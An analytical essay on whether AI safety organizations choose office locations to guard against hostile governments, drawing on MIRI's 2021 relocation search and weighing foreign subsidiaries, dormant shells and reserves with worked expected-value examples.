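The most detailed public record of a safety organization choosing a location comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the oldest groups in the field. In 2020 its staff were seriously considering moving to another country, most likely Canada, or elsewhere in the United States. By spring 2021 they had decided with "high probability" to leave the Bay Area and asked for advice in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*.

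MIRI mainly wanted a good place to think. Its ideal was a quiet campus of at least 20 acres, preferably 50, near nature and within driving distance of a city. Staff also had to enjoy living there, which meant affordable housing, tolerable weather and a culture friendly to LGBTQ people. They wanted to make friends locally, find jobs for their partners and receive visitors from the Bay Area easily.

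Several of MIRI's criteria for a location were political. It wanted an area that did not seem prone to riots or political violence, and that would still feel safe if the whole country became more chaotic. It also wanted government "at any level" to be very unlikely to turn strongly against technologists within the next ten years. It preferred a high but stable tax rate to a low one that might change, and mentioned the danger of a "tech backlash". The post gives no numerical weights, but most of these criteria fall under whether staff would like living there, which came after whether they could think there.

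After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had a list of 30 promising areas, all in the United States. The favourites were Bellingham, a town in Washington state near the Canadian border, and Peekskill, on the Hudson River north of New York City. Either move would have put MIRI under different local police and state taxes, but the same IRS, Congress and federal visa rules. MIRI was still open to suggestions of other countries, but if its leaders had mainly feared the federal government, they probably would not have spent so much time on American towns.

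Some readers thought a small town would make hiring much harder. One commenter, who mentioned Open Philanthropy but spoke personally, wrote that hiring good people was arguably MIRI's most important task. The commenter expected the move to most deter recruits with working partners, because two people can find jobs more easily in a large city.

In June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay, for several reasons, none of them political. Its leaders had become less sure of their research strategy and did not want to pay for a move based on a guess about what MIRI would look like in two or five years. They also planned to let more staff work from elsewhere. Bellingham had come to seem isolated, and dark in winter, and Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

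Safety leaders do think about hostile governments, and at least one group, MIRI, discussed them publicly in 2021. It was easier to be frank then, because no politician had yet singled out a safety organization. MIRI also worried mostly about disorder and resentment of rich technologists. An administration that audits a charity because of its research is a different threat, and a quiet campus would not protect against it.

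### Other moves and discussions

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk, had its first office in an Oxford college, as its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalls in *The history of 80,000 Hours*. The team later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and then, in 2019, to London. It left the United States during Trump's first term, but nobody in American politics was attacking AI safety groups then. The dates alone can't show whether politics motivated the move to London, and since the charity came from Oxford, a wish to return to Britain is at least as plausible.

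A Swiss fellowship on global catastrophic risks also moved to London, while the organization behind it stayed in Switzerland. Switzerland is politically very safe, but few people there worked on the subject. The organizers had found that a seasonal fellowship could not create a lasting community, because the fellows left when it ended. They still saw value in projects outside the main hubs and were considering some. Spreading projects out in this way is a kind of hedging, though the organizers did not connect it to any government.

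Online discussions of location mostly concern colleagues, culture and the cost of living. In *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, one commenter liked Silicon Valley because people there cared little about degrees or formal clothes, and another replied that Boston and New York had been just as relaxed. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) discusses whether a community with close ties to AI safety should leave the Bay Area. Its author and a colleague had each worked for four organizations there, and thought this was possible only because so many like-minded people lived in one place.

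One comment on that post does discuss political collapse. The commenter thought that anyone convinced the United States would fall apart within ten years should leave at once, because nobody can count on getting out just before it happens. The commenter was not convinced and stayed.

This suggests why few organizations would move even if many of their leaders were worried. Suppose a hostile act would cost an evaluator $10 million, the chance of one is 5%, and a foreign office would prevent half the loss. The office is then worth $250,000 as protection, less than the cost of one METR engineer. At a 50% chance it would be worth $2.5 million, which might be enough to justify opening it. These figures are invented, but they show how real fear can leave an organization's location unchanged until the danger seems much more likely.

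### From a threat to an office

To show that political risk explains an office's location, a researcher has to show that a government threatened the organization before it chose the location, that its leaders took the threat seriously, that the office reduced the danger, and that the leaders would have chosen differently without the threat.

The threats are real, but they came too late to explain much of the pattern. Apollo, LISA, MATS and GovAI all had some presence in London before November 2024. Their leaders could have foreseen trouble without a senator's letter, since Trump's return was possible throughout 2024. But people were thinking about it much less in early 2023, when Apollo's founders were choosing an office.

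It is harder to know how seriously leaders took the threats. GovAI presumably consulted lawyers after Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate it. By the following year it had opened an office in Washington, so its leaders either thought severe consequences were unlikely or thought the work there was worth the risk.

Most of the London offices also do little to reduce exposure to the American government. Leaders might have overestimated the protection, but if they were frightened enough to open an office abroad, they would probably have asked a lawyer how much it would protect them.

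For most entries in the table, there is little reason to think the threat changed the choice of location. MATS is the most likely exception, because it created its English company after the Cruz letter. But it was already running programmes in London and would probably have wanted a permanent office as it grew, whoever was president.

Political risk may still be important. An evaluator's leaders might fear it and still move to San Francisco because they think being near OpenAI matters more. The moves to America show that other considerations outweighed political risk, but they provide little evidence of how close the decisions were.

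### Hidden motives and missing cases

Organizations have good reasons to keep quiet about political fears, so their silence is weak evidence that they have none. RISC-V, for example, did not blame anyone for its move to Switzerland. Suppose five organizations had chosen their locations for political protection, and each independently had a one-in-five chance of admitting it. All five would stay silent about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

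Even if leaders hide their motives, their organizations' locations are visible in company registers, job advertisements and office addresses. A secret fear can explain where an organization is only if it led to some visible choice, and most visible choices since 2024 have favored the United States, the country the leaders supposedly fear. Hidden motives could still explain MATS's English company or a backup of research data on a foreign server. The conclusion about MATS would change if board minutes or legal advice from 2025 showed that it discussed American politics before creating the company, or if a former employee said so and documents supported the account.

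Several motives may also have acted together. A board that likes London for its researchers might like it slightly more for its distance from Congress, and would truthfully mention only the researchers. One way to separate the motives is to imagine removing each in turn. MATS would still have a London office without Trump, but would have no use for one without the mentors and fellows who want to be in Britain. LawZero's computing is different, because Canada and Germany might never have paid for it without their worries about relying on foreign technology.

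This method works badly when a decision is close. If a board were split evenly between London and New York, a small worry about politics could settle the choice and so matter as much as talent. A record of this happening would be good evidence that political risk affected the choice, even if the official announcement never mentioned it. The decisions described here don't look close, mostly because the organizations already had people or business in the places they chose. The least is known about Apollo's 2023 decision.

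The sample is also small. The 14 choices come from eight organizations, and Apollo made four of the choices. Many of these organizations share funders and alumni, so their decisions are not independent. Even if the eight were a random sample, finding no clear political move among them would prove little. If 30% of all safety organizations had chosen a location for political reasons, a random eight would include none of them about 6% of the time.

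Political risk could still drive the choice for a substantial minority of organizations, but they would have to be groups that attract little attention. The organizations in the table are the ones politicians and journalists are most likely to attack, and they have the money to move. If any organizations were choosing locations out of fear, these should be the first to do so. Two or three well-known groups moving their legal seats abroad in the same year would be enough to reverse this conclusion, because so few cases support it.

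The last difficulty is that nobody can count the organizations that were never founded. A researcher who could not get an American visa, or did not want to live under Trump, may have taken a job at a bank in Frankfurt instead of founding an evaluator in Berkeley. Chance meetings also matter a great deal in this field. According to *Location Discussion Takeaways*, Oliver Habryka would probably never have revived the forum LessWrong without knowing another member of the community socially, and both had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and its sister organization were there. If a visa refusal prevented such a meeting, no register would show it.

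If many founders were avoiding America, some of them would presumably start groups elsewhere and say so. LawZero and the French safety groups began where their founders already worked. Irving was well placed to start a nonprofit in London but went back to California in 2026, when the administration's hostility to AI safety was already clear. But Irving was returning to family in the Bay Area, which is a poor guide to what an Indian or German researcher would do. MATS could survey former fellows about whether they had turned down an American job or given up plans for an organization since 2025. If a large share blamed the government, political risk would be shaping the field in a way that can't be seen from where organizations have offices.

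## What an overseas office would protect

No safety organization is known to have opened a foreign office to protect itself from a government, but one might still have good reason to. Nobody seems to have published a detailed case for an AI evaluator doing this. The closest arguments come from people who advise American nonprofits in general. Blumberg, in *Why some US and international charities may want to have a headquarters*, thinks American groups should plan for the government shutting them down or freezing their money, but does not want them to leave. An independent affiliate abroad could hold reserves, accept foreign donations and support the staff who remain in the US. Blumberg calls this easy and inexpensive, but also sells legal advice and a course on how to do it.

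*Civil Society Isn't Prepared for Trump's Attacks* (2025), an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy by Yelena Litvinov and Tatyana Margolin, gives similar advice. Both previously worked at the Open Society Foundations and have seen governments in Hungary, Turkey and Russia use audits and frozen accounts against nonprofits. They think preparing early costs much less than reacting later.

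Applied to an evaluator, the argument has four premises:

1. A political shock could stop the American part of the organization from working.
2. The foreign part could carry on alone.
3. The same shock would not also stop the foreign part.
4. The protection is worth what it costs.

### Could a shock stop an American charity?

Nothing like this has happened to a safety organization. The IRS usually takes a long time to revoke a tax exemption, and a charity that loses it can keep operating with less money.

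But an executive order may be faster. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had spent months on an order invoking section 501(p) of the tax code. The order would let the president suspend a group's tax exemption immediately. The White House had denied in April that any such order was being prepared, according to *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (Executive Watch, 2026).

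A suspension alone would not close a charity, but the government can also freeze a group's assets under its sanctions powers. In 2001 it froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity it accused of funding Hamas, and the charity never reopened. An evaluator whose accounts were frozen could not pay salaries, and its staff might all have taken other jobs by the time a court ruled. The chance that an evaluator would face a terrorism order is very low but above zero, and whether it is high enough to matter depends on how much an overseas office would cost.

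### What a foreign office needs to carry on

To operate on its own, a foreign office needs its own legal entity and board, a bank account with reserves, and funders who can pay it directly. Its staff need the right to stay in the country. The office also needs copies of the organization's data and tools, and access to models.

A branch office lacks most of these. A British branch is part of the foreign company, not a separate legal entity, according to CMS's *Overseas companies operating in the UK*. Registering one costs £124, according to the British government's *Register as an overseas company*. If the American parent goes into liquidation, so does the branch, and the parent has 14 days to report that the process has begun, according to Companies House's *Overseas companies registered in the UK*.

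| What the office needs | Branch | Separate foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and board | Has neither | Has both, though the parent may be able to replace the board |
| Bank account and reserves | Any money belongs to the parent | Can hold its own money, if the parent transferred it in time |
| Funders able to pay it | Can receive grants only as part of the parent | Can sign its own grant agreements |
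| Staff with the right to stay | Sponsored staff lose their sponsor if the parent closes | Can sponsor staff itself |
| Data and tools | Can store copies, but the parent owns them | Can own or license copies |
| Model access | Depends on the parent's agreements | Needs its own agreement with each AI company |

Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that a subsidiary is a separate entity, which helps protect each company from the other's debts. But the parent may still control the subsidiary. For example, whoever controls MATS's American charity can replace the directors of its English company. In an extreme case, a receiver appointed by an American court could have that power.

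Miller Thomson, a Canadian law firm, describes a compromise for American nonprofits setting up in Canada, in which the Canadian body has two classes of member. The American parent is the only member of one class and can veto fundamental changes, while the people who run the Canadian body make up the other. This structure also helps satisfy Canada's tax agency, which expects a registered charity to make its decisions independently and in Canada. If the parent gives up more control, the foreign body can better survive without it, but the parent will find it harder to intervene if the foreign board turns to other work.

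Some of the tools are easy to copy. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so anyone can go on using it. But evaluators keep many of their test tasks secret so that AI companies can't train models on them, and confidential material from embedded work may have to stay at the company. An American court can also order a charity to produce any records it controls, even if they are stored in London. Litvinov and Margolin recommend keeping fewer records in case of a subpoena, which is good advice for a foundation but awkward for an evaluator, which needs records to defend its results.

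Even with all this in place, the office might fail because it lacks the right staff. If everyone who manages security, payroll and relations with AI companies is in Berkeley, a few researchers in London will struggle to run an evaluator by themselves. An organization could test this by having its London staff work for a month without help from Berkeley. It could then fix much of what went wrong, although a small evaluator may not want to duplicate its senior staff.

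### Would the same shock stop both offices?

What an overseas office would protect depends on the kind of shock. If the IRS revoked the American charity's exemption, a foreign company with its own money could continue. Pressure on an American foundation that funded both offices would hurt both, and sanctions could too. Limits on model access like those of June and September 2026 could stop the London office while the Berkeley office kept working.

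Governments in friendly countries may also become less sympathetic at about the same time. According to an article in Lawfare, the G7 concentrated on AI's risks in its 2023 code of conduct but paired them with AI's benefits in 2024. The British government removed "safety" from its AI institute's name in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office. Britain might become less willing to help an evaluator, though none of this shows that it would punish one.

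Charities also face political pressure outside America. Jonathan Brinsden, a London lawyer who advises American nonprofits, told Rao that Britain has politicized charities too, although in the US "the volume is a lot louder". In Canada, a Senate committee recommended in 2024 that groups spreading false information about the seal hunt should lose their tax exemption. McCarthy Tétrault's *U.S. Charities Are Looking North* (2025) gives this as an example of interference that charities have generally fended off. So if the US government turned hostile to charities, the British or Canadian government would be more likely to do the same, but this would be far from certain.

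Another objection is that the surviving office might not achieve much. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that safety groups outside the United States have very little influence over American AI companies, and that their foreign campaigns make it easier for American politicians to dismiss safety as a European idea. The office could also make a shock more likely, because the September 2025 memorandum directs investigators to look at nongovernmental organizations with "close foreign ties", according to Covington's *Practical advice for nonprofits and donors after the presidential memorandum* (2025).

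Leicht mainly criticizes attempts to regulate American companies from abroad, whereas a London team would be testing models. It could study models with downloadable weights while waiting for access to the others. It would also keep experienced people together until American politics changed, which might be worth more than anything they published in the meantime.

### A worked example

One way to estimate the yearly benefit of the office, as a share of the organization's normal yearly output, is to multiply four numbers:

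benefit = p × s × (1 − q) × v

Here p is the chance in any year of a shock that stops the American office for a year, and s is the share of the organization's output that comes from the foreign office. q is the chance that the shock also stops the foreign office, so 1 − q is the chance that the foreign office keeps working. v is how much more the foreign office's work is worth in a crisis than in a normal year.

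Suppose p is 5%, s is 30%, q is 60% and v is 1. These numbers are invented. The benefit is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.006, or 0.6% of a year's output. If running two offices reduces output by 5%, the hedge is worthwhile only if v is more than 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8, meaning that a year of the London office's work after a shock is worth more than about eight ordinary years of it. For comparison, 5% of METR's spending in 2025 was about $410,000, roughly what it would pay for one more member of technical staff in 2026.

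The next table changes one invented number at a time and keeps the cost at 5%.

| Assumption | Benefit if v is 1 | v needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.6% | 8.3 |
| Chance of a shock is 20% | 2.4% | 2.1 |
| Half the output comes from abroad | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| Shock stops the foreign office 20% of the time | 1.2% | 4.2 |
| Shock stops the foreign office 90% of the time | 0.15% | 33 |
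| Shock lasts three years | About 1.8% | 2.8 |

A year of work by a surviving overseas team could be worth far more than eight normal years, which would put v above 8. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes outside evaluators as the greatest concentration of expertise beyond the AI developers. If the government closed every independent evaluator in America, a team in London might be one of the few left that could warn the public about a dangerous model.

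But a government that hostile would probably also tell AI companies to stop sharing models with London. That would raise q, and if q were 95%, v would have to be about 67. If the government attacked only METR, London would be more likely to keep its access, but other evaluators could take over some of METR's work, so v would be closer to 1. So it is hard to imagine a shock that would make the foreign office extremely valuable without also endangering it. This is less of a problem for GovAI, which rarely needs unreleased models.

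The formula also leaves out shocks that stop only the foreign office. If putting 30% of the work in London exposed that work to a 2% yearly chance of losing model access for a year, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6% of a year's work. This would cancel the whole benefit in the original example. The interruptions of 2026 lasted weeks rather than a year, so the risk that a foreign office adds may be smaller.

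### If hiring already pays for the office

The answer changes if the organization has other reasons to want the office. If the London office lets it hire good people who would never move to California, and they add 5% to its output, they fully offset the output lost by running the office, and even 0.6% of protection is a net gain. If hiring recovers only 4.5 of the 5 points, the net loss is 0.5%, and v has to be just over 0.8 for the protection to make up for it. If hiring recovers three points, v has to be 3.3.

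A mistake of one percentage point in the hiring estimate would therefore matter more than all the political protection in this example. Hiring is also hard to estimate, because splitting a team makes its work harder. According to *Location Discussion Takeaways*, concentrating organizations in one place helps them get work done, while spreading them out helps them recruit.

Published arguments for opening in new cities rely mostly on these ordinary benefits. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes more shared offices because experienced professionals often can't relocate, and because researchers who all live in one place may come to think alike. The post does not mention hostile governments. It lists objections to its proposal, including that setting up an office takes capable people's time, which it treats as a more serious drawback than the money.

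Marius Hobbhahn took a similar view a year before co-founding Apollo in London. In *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?*, Hobbhahn, MaxRa and colleagues (2022) compared cities for the effective altruism movement. They roughly ranked their criteria by importance, with local culture first and the danger of war between great powers last. They warned that people in Chinese cities could go to prison for saying the wrong thing, but did not make a hostile host government a separate criterion. The post is the best available clue to how Hobbhahn thought about location, although it was about a whole movement and not a single evaluator.

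Apollo now has more of this accidental protection than most, because about nine-tenths of its staff were in Europe in mid-2026. With s at 90% and the other invented numbers unchanged, the benefit is 1.8%, and Apollo does not have to pay for a new office to get it. But it may be unable to run the European team separately, because its English company most likely belongs to the American one. A few legal agreements and some money in an English bank account would probably protect Apollo more than moving anyone. The same is true of MATS and GovAI.

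### Cheaper protection

METR has no foreign office, so it would have to pay the full cost of one. It could get some of the same protection for much less. Reserves are the simplest option and help with many problems besides political ones, but they are useless while the government has frozen them. An evaluator can also keep its accounts ready for an audit and set money aside for lawyers. Several organizations could share a legal defence fund, since they are unlikely to all need it at once. According to Common Dreams, American nonprofits discussed setting up emergency funds after the government threatened Open Society Foundations in 2025.

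A dormant foreign entity is a legal shell that an organization registers in advance and uses only in an emergency. Litvinov and Margolin suggest registering companies in other states or countries to receive donations and pay staff as consultants if the main charity has to stop. According to Charity Law Group's *US Charities Moving to Canada*, a Canadian nonprofit needs no office, employees or resident directors, and its address can be a supporter's home.

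A Canadian shell would have limited use. It cannot give Canadian donors tax receipts unless it registers as a charity. Even then, it cannot simply send money to an American charity, because Canadian law does not treat American charities as "qualified donees", as McCarthy Tétrault explains. Miller Thomson's *Never let a good crisis go to waste* calls moving the headquarters to Canada "effectively impossible" for international charities under current tax rules, which is much less encouraging than Blumberg's advice.

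The shell also needs a bank account before the emergency. UT Law CLE's *Beyond the Border* (2025), training material for American charities, advises allowing plenty of time to open one. Money is best transferred early too, because a charity that moves assets after an investigation begins may look as if it is hiding them. Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits* reports that some groups have been moving assets overseas. Litvinov and Margolin mention prepaid cards and cryptocurrency as ways to move funds, but an evaluator that wants governments to trust it should probably avoid both.

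If a shell would let a tenth of the organization's work continue, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the benefit is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.2% of output. For an organization with METR's 2025 budget, that is about $16,000 a year, which should cover the filings and some legal advice. The shell also makes it safer to wait. MIRI decided in 2021 to stay in the Bay Area unless "a new impetus" appeared, and an organization that already had a foreign entity and bank account could respond to such an impetus much faster.

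METR could instead spend the $410,000 on another engineer in Berkeley. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that if outside evaluators become clearly better than the government at testing models, officials will find it harder to justify moving that testing into intelligence agencies. Leicht admits that this is not "government-proof". But a foreign office helps only after a shock, while a stronger team at home is useful every year and might make a shock less likely.
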